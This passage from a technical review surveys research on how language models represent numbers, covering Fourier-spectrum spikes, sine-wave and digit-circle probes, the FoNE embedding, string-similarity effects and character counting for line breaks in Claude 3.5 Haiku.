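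A list of counts can't reliably reveal last digits, since numbers with different last digits may be equally common. Deqing Fu and colleagues therefore asked what a spike guarantees. For N numbers and a period T that divides N, they define Φ as the total power at periods T, T/2, T/3 and so on down to T/(T − 1). Their theorem has two parts:

- If Φ is zero, no linear probe can identify remainders modulo T better than chance.
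- However large Φ is, some embeddings have at least that much power and still don't allow any linear probe to do noticeably better than chance.

Φ/N equals the variance among the average embeddings for each remainder. It measures, for example, how far the average for numbers ending in 3 is from the average for numbers ending in 4, but not how widely individual numbers scatter around those averages.

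The first part holds for logistic regression, the type of probe in these experiments, because when all the averages are equal, the best fit gives the embedding no weight. It doesn't hold for every linear rule. Suppose the even numbers 0, 2 and 4 lie at −1, −1 and 2 on a line, and the odd numbers 1, 3 and 5 lie at 1, 1 and −2. Both groups average 0, so there is no power at period 2, but the rule "negative means even" still classifies four of the six numbers correctly.

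The proof of the second part uses embeddings with a single coordinate, e(n) = Ar + Bm, where r is the remainder when n is divided by the period T and m is the number of complete periods, so n = r + mT. With T = 10, the number 123 has r = 3 and m = 12. The table uses A = 5 and two values of B that the paper illustrates for the numbers 0 to 999.

| Number | r | m | Position, B = 0.03 | Position, B = 21 |
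|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3 | 0 | 15.00 | 15 |
| 4 | 4 | 0 | 20.00 | 20 |
| 13 | 3 | 1 | 15.03 | 36 |
| 14 | 4 | 1 | 20.03 | 41 |
| 123 | 3 | 12 | 15.36 | 267 |
| 124 | 4 | 12 | 20.36 | 272 |
| 993 | 3 | 99 | 17.97 | 2,094 |
| 994 | 4 | 99 | 22.97 | 2,099 |

With B = 0.03, every number ending in 3 lies between 15 and 18, and every number ending in 4 lies between 20 and 23, so nine cut-offs can separate all ten digits. With B = 21, the numbers ending in 3 are spread along the whole line, 21 apart, with numbers ending in other digits between them.

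A linear probe on one coordinate can only divide the line into ten stretches and assign a digit to each. A stretch of length L contains at most L/21 + 1 numbers with the assigned digit. The whole line is 2,124 long, so the probe can get at most 111 of the 1,000 numbers right, and guessing would get 100. Yet the power at period 10 is the same for both values of B, because changing B shifts every digit's average position by the same amount.

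If B is 50, the formula becomes e(n) = 5n, an evenly spaced number line. So even a plain interval scale has power at period 10, but no spike, because the neighbouring periods have similar power. With B = 21, the power at period 10 is nearly six times the level expected from the neighbouring periods, so the spike is easy to see. The formal proof sets B above 45, which leaves little or no visible spike. The theorem is strictly about power, so the B = 21 example is the better argument against trusting spikes.

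Real embeddings have many coordinates, which a probe can combine. If a second coordinate contained m, the probe could subtract 21 times that coordinate from the first and recover 5r. The probe fails to recover the remainder only when it can't cancel the other variation among numbers with the same remainder.

### The same text, different architectures

To test whether this happens in practice, Deqing Fu and colleagues trained several language models on the same 10 billion tokens of web text. The models had roughly 300 million parameters, far fewer than most models discussed so far. They fitted linear probes to the embeddings of 0 to 999 and tested the probes on numbers left out of the fitting. They report Cohen's κ, which rescales accuracy so that chance is 0 and a perfect score is 100.

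The Transformer scored 96 for period 2 and 85 for period 10, which correspond to accuracies of 98% and 87%. Gated DeltaNet, a recent recurrent network, scored 95 and 78. An LSTM, an older kind of recurrent network, stayed at chance for every period, although its spectrum had more power at period 10 than the Transformer's. Along the direction that best separates last digits, the ratio of between-digit to within-digit variance was about a hundred times smaller in the LSTM than in the Transformer. The LSTM's spectrum closely resembled that of the raw counts, so its embeddings may contain little more than how common each number is.

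The optimizer, the procedure that adjusts the parameters during training, can't explain the LSTM's failure, because the Transformer scored 72 for period 10 even with the LSTM's optimizer. The LSTM was smaller than the Transformer, but reducing it from 12 layers to 4 made no difference.

Results for other periods suggest that the Transformer mainly learned last digits. It scored near chance for periods such as 3, 7 and 9. It scored 35 for period 4, but a probe that only distinguished odd from even numbers would score 33.

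The Transformer scored only 64 for period 5, although a number's last digit determines its remainder modulo 5. A linear probe for period 5 has to group 2 with 7 and 3 with 8, but the two digits in each pair lie at opposite points on a circle of period 10. No linear probe can group all five pairs using that circle alone, so a code that makes remainders modulo 10 readable may not make remainders modulo 5 equally readable. The probe needs a separate feature of period 5, and the lower score suggests that this feature is less precise.

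### What the training text contributes

Deqing Fu and colleagues then trained the same Transformer on altered versions of the text, or limited which tokens it could use together. The table shows κ for period 10.

| Change | κ |
|---|---|
| None | 85.4 |
| At most 8 numbers visible together | 77.2 |
| Context of 64 tokens | 72.0 |
| At most 2 numbers visible together | 53.0 |
| Context of 8 tokens | 51.7 |
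| Context of 4 tokens | 47.3 |
| Only 1 number visible at a time | 45.0 |
| Context of 2 tokens | 40.3 |
| Number sequences swapped between documents | 28.8 |
| Each number replaced by a random draw | chance |

The random draws preserved only how common each number was, and the swaps kept the numbers in order but separated them from their surrounding words. The spectrum barely changed in any of these experiments. How common each number is therefore suffices to produce the spikes, but whether remainders can be read out depends on the words around each number.

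The Transformer's score depends on more than one source of information. A model that was never given two numbers together still scored 45, so the words around a number carry some information about its last digit. Giving it eight numbers together recovered most of the remaining score. Word2vec and another older method based on co-occurrence scored 29 and 27 on the same text, which suggests that the Transformer also uses the available information better.

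### Addition and tokenization

Models can also learn remainders from arithmetic training alone, depending on how they split numbers into tokens. Deqing Fu and colleagues trained Transformers from scratch on two addition tasks, using tokens for numbers up to 999. In one task, the numbers had up to nine digits and could take up three tokens. In the other, every number and answer fitted in one token.

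To add 1,600 and 2,700, a model in the first task has to add 600 and 700, write 300 and carry 1. Each token of the answer is therefore a sum modulo 1,000. Models trained on this task with either of two optimizers developed clear spikes at periods 2, 5 and 10 and reached nearly perfect κ for those periods. A probe that mapped the embeddings onto a circle identified the last digit of 84% of held-out numbers.

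In the single-token task, answers never exceeded 999, so the models never had to wrap around. Their spectra varied with the optimizer and the random starting values, and κ stayed near chance for every period. The circular probe was right only 11% of the time. In one run, the model memorized its training problems and much later began to solve new ones, but its remainders were still not readable. A model can therefore learn to add without developing a modular code.

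The need to calculate modulo 1,000 helps explain why the model favours periods that divide 1,000. It is less clear why 2, 5 and 10 stand out, because 1,000 has other divisors. A model could also use other waves, such as one that completes three cycles between 0 and 1,000.

### Sine-wave probes

Fitting a probe to a wave is a more direct test than looking for a spike, because the probe has to recover each number's position on the circle. Feucht and colleagues fitted such probes to sums in Llama-3.1-8B for every whole-number period from 1 to 150. From about layer 15, the fit was clearly best at periods 2, 5, 10 and 20, but among the longer waves, good fits were spread over many neighbouring periods. Some of this blurring is unavoidable, because the sums only went up to 398, and over that range waves of period 100 and 105 drift apart by only a fifth of a cycle. The evidence for a period of exactly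 100 is therefore weaker than for a period of exactly 10.

Štefánik and colleagues ranked the waves in the number embeddings of eight models from the Llama 3, OLMo 2 and Phi 4 families by strength, and found that all the models had the same top 63. They chose 63 because it was the largest number that gave perfect agreement, but random word fragments didn't show comparable agreement. Since raw counts produce spikes too, the shared waves could partly reflect similar training text. We can't conclude from them that all the models encode remainders equally well.

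The probes give stronger evidence. Štefánik and colleagues designed one that compares weighted sums of the activations with sine waves sampled at every number from 0 to 999, then outputs the number whose wave values match best. Training sets each wave's period, height and starting point. Because the waves also specify values for numbers missing from the training data, the researchers could test the probe on those numbers. In the natural-text tests mentioned earlier, the sine-wave probes were over 90% accurate in most cases across the six models.

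A probe trained on one layer of Llama 3.2 1B also worked well on most other layers, except the first and last. In all six models, probes trained on every layer but one were close to 100% accurate on the missing layer when it was an intermediate one. A Transformer layer adds its output to the existing hidden state, so much of the number's representation can pass through without each layer rebuilding it. Štefánik and colleagues examined the parts of each layer in Llama 3.2 1B and found that this carrying forward was the main reason for the consistency across layers.

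### Does a more precise wave improve arithmetic?

Štefánik and colleagues also fitted probes to recover the results of calculations. The probes were right more often when the model's own answer was correct, which suggests that precise waves help the model calculate, but this correlation doesn't establish cause and effect.

They therefore constructed an artificial hidden state for each number from 0 to 999 that the probe decoded as that number. When a model was about to answer wrongly, they mixed its hidden state with the artificial state for the correct answer. With the best layer and mixing proportion, this corrected up to 30% of errors in multiplication and 42% in division. Later layers can therefore use an answer encoded in these waves. But the intervention supplies the correct answer, so it doesn't show that imprecise waves caused the original errors.

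A smaller experiment by Kadlčík and colleagues tests precision without supplying the answer. Their sine-wave probe misread the Llama 3.2 1B embeddings of four numbers (0, 4, 977 and 999), so they adjusted those embeddings to fit the pattern of the others. Errors fell from 17.6% to 13.0% in additions with these numbers, and from 8.5% to 7.7% in multiplications. This is better evidence that regular waves improve arithmetic, but it comes from four numbers in one model. Sine waves also can't be the only good code, since OLMo 2 32B adds almost perfectly with embeddings that the probe reads badly.

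A periodic pattern that probes can read may also have no effect on the answer. *A minimal probe of task modeling in language models* (2026) describes a counting experiment on several open models, some with more than 20 billion parameters. Probes could read a position on a circle of period 10 in every model, though in all except two they did no better than a smooth linear code would allow. Rotating this position to add between 1 and 9 to the count changed at most 6 of 180 answers per model, and never to the intended digit. Random changes of the same kind had just as much effect.

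### What exact decoding shows about scale

Identifying 347 exactly is compatible with every scale type in Stevens's table, because it requires only that each number have its own hidden state, as with the lookup table discussed at the start.

The sine-wave probes can recognize held-out numbers, so the code must vary in a regular way with the number. If embeddings were arbitrary labels, knowing those of 346 and 348 wouldn't help anyone recognize 347. The sine-wave probes also did better than a probe that Kadlčík and colleagues built from binary digits, so not every systematic code fits equally well.

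A code made only of sine waves represents equal differences between numbers as equal rotations, as the helix does. But a flexible probe can succeed even if the code does not have this form, because a sum of enough waves can approximate any smooth curve from 0 to 999, including a logarithm. The probes had at least 100 waves available, but in the middle layers of Llama 3.2 1B they relied on only a few, which makes a truly periodic code more likely there. Probes for OLMo 2 7B and Phi 4 spread their weight over more waves.

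The held-out numbers also came from the same range as the training numbers, so the tests show that the pattern holds for unseen numbers within that range, but they don't show whether it continues beyond 999. Accurate decoding does not rule out the logarithmic geometry that Cacioli found.

### Exact arithmetic with circles alone

Studies of trained models can't easily show whether a number code needs a line for magnitude, because the models may contain both lines and circles. *FoNE* (Zhou, Fu and colleagues, 2025) instead introduces an embedding that contains only circles, the Fourier Number Embedding. It gives each number a single token and uses one circle for each digit, with periods 10, 100, 1,000 and so on. The number 347 lies at 252 degrees on the first circle, 169.2 on the second and 124.9 on the third. The model outputs a pair of coordinates for each digit of its answer, and the decoder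 picks the nearest of ten points on a circle.

The researchers trained small Transformers from scratch with this embedding and with three alternatives. One alternative, xVal, multiplies a learned vector by the number's value, so it represents numbers almost purely by magnitude along a line. The table shows accuracy on held-out problems.

| Encoding | Decimal addition | Subtraction | Multiplication |
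|---|---|---|---|
| FoNE | 100% | 100% | 98.6% |
| One token per digit | 99.9% | 99.7% | 81.2% |
| Several digits per token | 97.9% | 91.7% | 8.1% |
| xVal | 0.4% | 3.4% | 0% |

FoNE needed 6,400 training examples to reach 99% accuracy on six-digit decimal addition, 1/64 as many as encodings that use ordinary tokens. In the 2026 conference version, Zhou and colleagues report that a model with 38 million parameters outperformed a fine-tuned Llama-3.2-1B on addition, subtraction and multiplication.

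Exact arithmetic therefore doesn't require a separate magnitude coordinate. The circles still encode magnitude, because the longest one covers the whole range and gives each number a different position, like a number line bent into a ring. The shorter circles add the precision it lacks, but they need suitable periods. Accuracy fell below 5% when Zhou and colleagues based the periods on 5 or 7 instead of 10. On a circle of period 5, for example, the digits 2 and 7 coincide.

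xVal's failure doesn't show that a line is useless, only that it is a poor way to store exact values. Kreitner, Hager and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Numeracy in Language Models through Single-token Number Encodings*, point out that xVal has to fit its numbers between −5 and 5. A million evenly spaced numbers would then be only 0.00001 apart. Some designers add a magnitude term to the circles instead of choosing between them. The encoder in *Rethinking Evaluation for Principled Generalization Using a Kripkean Challenge* (2026) combines circles with periods from a thousandth to a trillion with a term based on log₁₀(|x| + 1), which provides a rough indication of size.

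FoNE is less suited to multiplication over a wide range. Kreitner and colleagues tested it on numbers with up to 15 significant digits and found that a small model could learn addition but struggled with multiplication and division. Adding two numbers turns each circle independently of the others. In multiplication of whole numbers, the last digit of the product depends only on the last digits of the factors, but each higher digit also depends on the digits below it. Kreitner and colleagues argue that a network has to decode the circles into digits, multiply, carry and encode the result.

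Kreitner and colleagues also tried taking the logarithm of each number before placing it on the circles. Multiplication then becomes a rotation, because the logarithm of a product is the sum of the logarithms, but addition no longer has a simple rule. The circles now preserve equal ratios instead of equal differences. They tried to build a model that could use both encodings and choose between them for each operation, but they couldn't get it to work.

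## Codes for digits and strings rather than whole values

The FoNE embedding has a circle for each digit, and this design made exact arithmetic possible. Levy and Geva looked for the same kind of code in two pre-trained models, Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B, and found that simple probes could recover a number's digits one at a time far more reliably than its whole value. Other experiments suggest that models treat numbers partly as strings of characters, so that 199 resembles 799. Some of the number lines described so far may therefore be by-products of how people write numbers.

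### A circle for each decimal place

Levy and Geva gave the models the numbers from 1 to 2,000 with no surrounding text and took the hidden state at each number's last token. For each decimal place, they fitted a linear probe that maps the hidden state to a circle on which the digits 0 to 9 lie 36 degrees apart. For 347, the hundreds probe should output 108 degrees, the tens probe 144 and the units probe 252. They fitted the probes to 1,800 numbers, tested them on the other 200, and counted a number as correct only if every digit was right. They also tried probes for digits in other bases. The table shows the average accuracy from layer 3 onwards, with the best layer in brackets.

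| Base | Llama 3 8B | Mistral 7B |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 16% (24%) | 13% (28%) |
| 5 | 67% (84%) | 72% (98%) |
| 9 | 7% (11%) | 8% (23%) |
| 10 | 91% (96%) | 92% (100%) |
| 11 | 8% (12%) | 12% (29%) |
| 2,000 | 0% (2%) | 0% (3%) |

Llama has a single token for each number up to 999, while Mistral splits numbers into digits, so the code doesn't require a model to receive the digits separately.

Bases 9 and 11 offer the fairest comparison with base 10, because numbers up to 2,000 have at most four digits in all three. Base 5 does better than bases 9 and 11 because its last digit depends only on the last decimal digit, while theirs depends on all the decimal digits. Base 2 has the same advantage, but numbers near 2,000 have 11 binary digits, and an error in any one of them makes the whole number wrong.

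In base 2,000, each number below 2,000 is a single digit, and neighbouring numbers are only 0.18 degrees apart on the circle. An error of one degree would shift the decoded number by 5 or 6, whereas in base 10 any error below 18 degrees still gives the right digit. The failure in base 2,000 therefore shows only that a single circle doesn't encode the whole value precisely. The sine-wave probes described earlier combine many waves and recovered most numbers up to 999 exactly.

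The probes could also succeed if the tens circle had more than ten points. On the helix's smooth circle of period 100, the numbers 30 to 39 cover an arc of 32.4 degrees. A probe that rotates this circle by 16.2 degrees brings all ten numbers within 18 degrees of the position for 3, so rounding gives the right tens digit. With little noise, Levy and Geva's probes would work equally well on a true digit code and on a helix.

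Sun, Stolfo and Sachan (2025), in *Probing for Arithmetic Errors in Language Models*, found digit circles in a third model, Gemma 2 2B. They read the first digit of three-digit sums from the model's state at the equals sign. In the last few layers, a circular probe identified the digit the model was about to write about 92% of the time, while a regression on the digit's value did badly at every layer. But Gemma writes one digit per token, so these layers may mostly reflect the choice of the next token.

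Levy and Geva trained their probes only on numerals, but at layer 14 of Llama the probes also correctly decoded 68.6% of the number words from "zero" to "fifty". The word "twenty-two" has no characters in common with 22, so the digit code can't consist only of features of the written numeral. But English number words name the tens and units separately, so this doesn't show that Llama converts a whole value into digits.

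### Identity without order

Three ten-point circles have 1,000 combinations of positions, enough to identify every number from 0 to 999, but they don't by themselves put the numbers in order. On each circle, 9 lies next to 0, and nothing marks where counting starts. Nothing marks which circle has the highest place value, either. Swapping the hundreds and units circles would give 347 the code of 743, and every number would still have its own code. The circles therefore form a nominal scale for whole values, with modular structure within each decimal place.

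To tell that 301 is larger than 299, a readout has to order the digits on each circle from 0 to 9, compare the hundreds first, and compare the tens only if the hundreds are equal. A weighted sum of the circles' coordinates can't do this, because each circle's contribution rises for half a turn and falls for the other half, so it never puts the ten digits in order. The best weighted sum of the three circles would explain about 63% of the variance in the numbers from 0 to 999, which is enough for a rough estimate of size.

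Suppose a digit code instead had ten separate directions for each place, one for each digit. A linear probe could then weight the hundreds digit by 100, the tens digit by 10 and the units digit by 1, and the sum would give an evenly spaced number line. Recovering n with a linear probe therefore doesn't show that the model itself represents magnitude, because the ranking of the places may come from the probe's weights.

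### Changing one digit

Levy and Geva tested whether Llama uses the digit circles by giving it prompts such as "375 + 0 =". At layer 3, they reversed the state at 375 along the two directions of the tens probe. This moves the tens digit to the opposite side of its circle, from 7 to 2, so the answer should become 325. They repeated this for all three digit places and every number from 0 to 999.

The answer was exactly right in 15% of cases for the hundreds digit, 10% for the tens and 15% for the units. It came within about one step of the changed digit in 47 to 50% of cases. A random number would come that close in about 19% of cases for the hundreds digit but only about 0.3% for the units digit, so the units result is the most convincing.

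These rates are low, but pushing along a magnitude probe's direction hit its target in under 1% of cases, so the digit circles affect the answer more precisely than the line does. Levy and Geva had to enlarge the reversed component by a factor of 19, the largest they could use before the model stopped answering with numbers, and this may have pushed the state outside its normal range. They also accept that the model may encode numbers in other ways at the same time. As with the probes, a smooth circle of period 100 would give the same result, because reversing it also adds or subtracts 50.

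### Errors that are close in digits

When Levy and Geva asked Llama to add seven numbers, most of its wrong answers were off by a multiple of 10 or 100, such as 823 or 633 for a sum of 833. A noisy number line should produce answers closer to the right value, such as 831 or 834. When Llama added four to eight numbers, about 80% of its wrong answers had only one wrong digit, often not the last one. GPT-4o, a much larger closed model, was also usually off by a multiple of 10 when it made mistakes adding 15 numbers.

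This counts against the model adding on a single noisy number line, but it doesn't establish that the model handles each digit independently. Errors of 10 are equally consistent with a helix, as they were in GPT-J. A missed carry into the tens column would also turn 833 into 823, as in Wen and colleagues' account of longer sums.

Levy and Geva also had Llama compare numbers that differ in one digit. If Llama compared noisy magnitudes, it should be much more accurate on 121 against 921 than on 121 against 122. Its accuracy was 94% when the units digit differed, 97% for the tens and 92% for the hundreds, so it didn't consistently rise with the difference in value. The prompt may have caused many of these errors, since the instruction-tuned version of Llama 3 8B was almost perfect at comparing numerals in Cacioli's study.

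Errors in multiplication follow a different pattern. In *Close enough?*, Bolton, Tilaye and Day (2026) gave 16,991 multiplication problems to five models with about 1 to 3 billion parameters. One of them, Qwen3.5-2B, got the tens digit wrong 3,542 times, and in 92.7% of these cases the wrong digit had the same parity (odd or even) as the right one, compared with 44% expected by chance. So if the right answer is 2,491 (47 × 53), 2,471 is a more typical mistake than 2,481.

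Noise on a ten-point circle would mostly confuse neighbouring digits, which always differ in parity. The model therefore probably has a separate, more reliable feature of period 2. In the two highest columns, by contrast, 64% and 85% of the errors were off by one, which is what noisy carrying would produce. Wen's carry model fitted the error rates for two-digit multiplication worse than a flat line did.

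The parity effect was weaker in two other Qwen models, at 68 to 70%, and absent in Llama 3.2 3B and Gemma 4 E2B. The Llama and Gemma models solved fewer than 30% of the problems and may often have been guessing. Bolton and colleagues report that Qwen3.5-2B's wrong answers were off by only 1.1% on average. This is weak evidence that the model encodes magnitude, because a wrong tens digit changes a product such as 2,491 by at most a few percent.

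### Numbers as strings

In the text that language models are trained on, 911 appears both as a quantity and as a string of characters to dial. In *What is a Number, That a Large Language Model May Know It?*, Marjieh, Veselovsky and colleagues (2025) asked six models to rate the similarity of every pair of numbers from 0 to 999 on a scale from 0 to 1. The models included GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and two sizes of Llama 3.1, so the evidence covers models with well over 8 billion parameters, but it comes from the models' answers, not their hidden states.

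Marjieh and colleagues modelled the ratings as a mixture of edit distance and logarithmic distance. Edit distance is the smallest number of character insertions, deletions or replacements needed to turn one string into the other. Their logarithmic distance is 1 − exp(−|log x − log y|), which equals one minus the ratio of the smaller number to the larger. The table compares both with the distance on three digit circles of radius 1.

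| Pair | Difference | Edit distance | Logarithmic distance | Distance on digit circles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 199 and 200 | 1 | 3 | 0.005 | 1.07 |
| 199 and 100 | 99 | 2 | 0.497 | 0.87 |
| 199 and 799 | 600 | 1 | 0.751 | 1.90 |

Edit distance and logarithmic distance rank the pairs in opposite orders. By edit distance, 199 is closest to 799, and by logarithmic distance it is closest to 200. A code for digits differs from a code for strings, because 9 and 0 are neighbours on the digit circles, which puts 199 closest to 100.

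To test how much context matters, Marjieh and colleagues also wrote the numbers in programming notation, either as integers, such as int(199), or as strings, such as str(199). The table shows the average share of the variance in the ratings that each distance explains.

| Context | Logarithmic distance alone | Edit distance alone | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.61 | 0.21 | 0.73 |
| int | 0.65 | 0.16 | 0.72 |
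| str | 0.41 | 0.31 | 0.62 |

Edit distance adds about 0.12 to what logarithmic distance explains with no context, 0.08 with int and 0.21 with str. Context changes how much each distance contributes, but both still contribute. Some influence from string similarity is reasonable, because "similar" is ambiguous and a person might also call 199 and 799 similar. The influence that remains with int is harder to explain this way. When the researchers told the models that the numbers were in base 4, edit distance explained slightly more than logarithmic distance in Llama 3.1 70B, although it had explained only a seventh as much in base 10.

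The study found the same mixture inside Llama 3.1 8B. The output of a probe trained to predict the logarithmic distance between two numbers correlated at 0.92 with that distance, but also at 0.39 with edit distance. The two distances correlate with each other at only 0.27, so the probe's output also reflects some string similarity.

In the final experiment, the models chose between two test tubes. For a target concentration of 785 parts per million, the options might be 685, which differs in one character, and 791, which is much closer in value. Llama 3.1 8B chose the wrong tube 36.9% of the time with three-digit numbers and 47.0% with five-digit numbers. The 70B version was wrong 11.4% and 19.0% of the time, and GPT-4o 0.02% and 0.41%.

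Marjieh and colleagues attribute these errors to string similarity. But 47% is close to chance, and the experiment had no control questions in which both options were equally similar to the target as strings. Some questions were also harder than the example. For a target of 399, the options could be 299 and 311, which are 100 and 88 away. The results clearly show that string similarity does little harm to GPT-4o's choices, but how much it harms Llama's is less clear.

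### Numbers in text embeddings

String similarity has a stronger effect in embedding models, which turn a whole text into one vector so that search engines can find similar texts. Opitz and Michail (2026), in *Embedding Models Measure in Peculiar Ways*, tested 24 of them on 50 random integers and 50 random decimals between −1,000 and 1,000. In 19 models, the similarity between embeddings correlated more strongly with shared text than with closeness in value. For pairs of integers, shared characters were the better predictor in all 24. In two widely used models, the embedding of "2.5 meters" was closer to that of "7.5 meters" than to that of "3 meters".

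Opitz and Michail measured closeness by the plain difference between two numbers, which puts a compressed code at a disadvantage. In Marjieh's study, replacing logarithmic distance with the plain difference lowered the variance explained by the mixture from 0.73 to 0.57.

They also tried to recover physical distances by summing the absolute differences between two embeddings' coordinates, with a separate weight for each coordinate, but the weights barely helped. If magnitude lies along a direction that combines many coordinates, this sum can't isolate it, though a linear probe could. The study therefore shows that similarity scores are a poor guide to quantity, but these embeddings may still contain a number line.

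### Jumps at 10 and 100

Cacioli found jumps in distance at 10 and 100, which show that digit count affects the hidden states of ordinary language models too. For numbers between 4 and 20, after accounting for logarithmic distance, whether two numbers lie on opposite sides of 10 explained a further 5 to 27% of the variance in their distances. The gap from 9 to 10 was 1.4 to 2.3 times the average gap between other neighbouring numbers, whereas a smooth logarithmic code would make it about average. Allowing for a jump at 100 improved the fit 4 to 13 times as much as allowing for one at 10, while allowing for one at 150 hardly improved it.

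Cacioli also looked for a jump in temperatures at about 22°C, where "cold" might become "hot", and found none. The other jumps therefore seem to come from the written form of numbers. However, "hot" and "cold" have no sharp boundary, so this control can't exclude jumps between more clearly separated categories.

Another control replaced the numbers with 17 invented words, such as "glorp" and "blicket". When the prompt stated the words' order, distances between their hidden states followed that order closely, with only a slight jump at the position corresponding to 10. Models can therefore arrange items by rank without relying on digits or shared characters, though the arrangement may partly reflect where each word appeared in the prompt.

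### Could digits alone produce the number line?

In a control experiment by AlQuabeh and colleagues, random letter strings produced nearly the same line as numbers in Pythia. This is the best evidence that codes for strings, rather than for whole values, could produce that line.

In Cacioli's study of Weber's law, digit count accounted for much less of the variance in distances than the logarithm did. But 24 of the 26 numbers in that study are a single digit or a digit followed by zeros, so the first digit and the digit count together determine their size. The result therefore rules out a code for digit count alone, but not one that combines digit count with the first digit's value.

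Marjieh's ratings allow a stricter test, because they cover every number from 0 to 999. If a model's ratings depended only on whether two numbers have the same length and the same first character, logarithmic distance could explain at most about 51% of the variance in the ratings. It explained 61% on average and 78% in Llama 3.1 70B, so these two features can't account for the whole pattern. In GPT-4o, it explained only 43%, which the two features could account for.

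To do better, the ratings must reflect that 2 is closer to 3 than to 9, which is already a form of magnitude, if only for one digit. Yuchi and colleagues trained a probe on both decimal and scientific notation. Their result gives some further support to a code for size, because the number of digits written is a poor guide to size across the two notations.

Shared characters and digit count therefore probably exaggerate the number line and distort it around powers of ten, but they don't create all of it. It is harder to tell whether the rest comes from the magnitude of the whole number or from digits weighted by their place. Pairs such as 299 and 300 would help distinguish the two, because they are almost equal in value but share no digits. A code for whole values should put 299 much closer to 300 than to 201, while a code dominated by the first digit should put it much closer to 201.

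## Quantities the model counts for itself: characters, depths and ranks

When a prompt contains a number, the model's representation of it may come partly from its digits. But models also have to track quantities that never appear in the text. For example, if no line of a document is longer than 50 characters, a model can predict the next line break only by counting how many characters the current line already contains. Its input tokens don't specify their length, so it has to compute the count, and its representation of that count can't come from shared digits.

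### Counting characters in Claude 3.5 Haiku

Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2026), in *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, studied how Anthropic's model Claude 3.5 Haiku predicts where lines break. Unlike most models discussed so far, Haiku is closed and its size is not public. The researchers removed the line breaks from ordinary prose and inserted new ones at widths from 15 to 150 characters. By the third line of a text, Haiku predicted the breaks in the right places with high probability at every width.

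One prompt has a 50-character line limit and stops 42 characters into a line, where the next word should be "aluminum". This word and the space before it would bring the line to 51 characters, so the model should start a new line. In a matching prompt, the next word is "tin", which fits.

A linear probe recovered the character count after layer 1 with an R² of 0.985. For counts spread evenly from 1 to 150, this means a typical error of about five characters. However, when Gurnee and colleagues averaged Haiku's hidden states for each count, they found that the averages lie on a twisting curve rather than a straight line. Six principal components captured 95% of the variance among these averages.

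The researchers also approximated each hidden state as a sum of a few directions, called features, from a very long list. Ten features track the count, and each responds to a range of values. One is active from about 35 to 55 characters and another from about 45 to 65. Usually two are active at once, and their relative strengths show where the count lies on the curve. Lists of different lengths produced features with very similar ranges.

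A curve is a compromise between placing the counts on a straight line and giving each its own perpendicular direction. On a straight line, keeping 150 counts distinguishable would require very large activations at the far end. Separate perpendicular directions would require 150 dimensions. A curve that bends through six dimensions keeps neighbouring counts apart without large activations.

### Turning one curve against another

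To calculate how much room is left on the line, Haiku has to compare the count with the line's width, which it represents on a second curve at the newline tokens. Attention heads make this comparison. Each head uses linear transformations to calculate a query from the current token's hidden state and a key from each earlier token's hidden state, then copies the most information from the tokens whose keys best match the query.

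In the hidden states, the representation of a character count of i is most similar to that of a line width of i, but their cosine similarity is never much above 0.25. One head's transformations rotate the count and width curves relative to each other, so that a count of i matches a slightly larger width, i + ε, almost perfectly. The head therefore attends strongly to the previous newline when the current line is about ε characters short of the limit.

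In a simplified picture, the count i and the width k both lie on a circle of period T, and the head turns the count forward by ε. The match between query and key is then cos(2π(k − i − ε)/T), which depends only on the difference k − i and is largest when that difference is ε. If the count and the width were single values on a line, the match would be their product, which does not peak at any particular difference.

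A single such head can't give the exact number of characters remaining. The first one that Gurnee and colleagues examined produces similar outputs for 5 and 17. Haiku uses several heads with different values of ε, and their outputs add up to a curve on which the numbers of characters remaining are evenly spaced.

The model then compares this number with the length of the next word. About 90% of the way through the model, the two quantities vary in almost perpendicular directions, so a flat boundary can separate words that fit from words that don't. In 91% of comparisons on real text, a boundary fitted in three dimensions ranked a place that needed a line break above one that didn't. Some errors arise because the model can't always predict the next word.

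Several interventions support this account. Removing the six-dimensional count subspace made Haiku's predictions much worse only where the next token was a newline. In the "aluminum" prompt, Gurnee and colleagues replaced the average state for 42 characters with the average for other counts. Making this replacement in only the six dimensions was enough to change whether the model broke the line. Replacing the number of characters remaining also changed this decision.

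They also disrupted the count by editing the prompt instead of the hidden states. In records of changes to computer code, the string "@@" can mark a place from which to start counting. Inserting it into the "aluminum" prompt, without changing the length of the line, drew some heads' attention away from the previous newline and disrupted the line break. Most of the 180 two-character strings they tried had only a moderate effect.

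### Does Haiku use equal differences?

If Haiku's code were logarithmic, turning the curve by a fixed amount would correspond to a fixed ratio instead of a fixed difference. Suppose a head responds when a 50-character line has reached 42 characters. The table shows when it would respond on wider lines.

| Line width | Equal differences | Equal ratios |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 42 | 42 |
| 100 | 92 | 84 |
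| 150 | 142 | 126 |

Words don't get longer when lines get wider, so only equal differences are useful here. Haiku's success at every width is therefore evidence that it uses differences, at least approximately. The shape of the curve also fits this account, because waves that turn by the same angle for each character explain at most 10% less of the curve's variance than the same number of principal components.

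This is better evidence for an interval scale than an evenly spaced probe output, since the model needs the difference itself to place the line break. But Gurnee and colleagues report only the average offset for each head, so the offset may vary somewhat with the count. They also replaced the count in just one prompt. The task doesn't test for a ratio scale because it requires only differences, although a character count has a natural zero at the start of the line.

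Haiku's resolution falls as the character count grows, with features for larger counts responding to wider ranges. Gurnee and colleagues compare this with human and animal perception of number. As with the human number line, this could be because larger counts lie closer together or because they are noisier. Noise is plausible given how Haiku counts. Its first attention heads estimate the count by multiplying the number of tokens since the last newline by an average length of about four characters, with a correction for long or short tokens. Errors in this estimate would build up along the line of text. If they were independent, they would grow with the square root of the count, more slowly than Weber's law predicts.

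T-Tech's *Chasing the Counting Manifold in Open LLMs* (2026) repeats part of the analysis in open models, using lines of 150 characters. Linear probes recovered the count less precisely than in Haiku. The best R² was 0.79 in Llama 3.1 8B, 0.85 in Qwen3-8B and 0.87 in Gemma 2 9B, with typical errors of about 16 to 20 characters. The average hidden states again formed a curve, but in these models three components captured at least 94% of its variance.

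In the plane of the first two components, the angle in Llama grew almost linearly with the count, with an R² of 0.98. If the angle had followed the logarithm of the count from 1 to 150, a linear fit would have had an R² of only about 0.8. One full turn took about 155 characters in all three models. This may reflect the width of the lines, since T-Tech tested only one width. T-Tech also didn't intervene on the hidden states, so the study doesn't show that these models subtract the count from the width as Haiku does.

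### Distance along a curve

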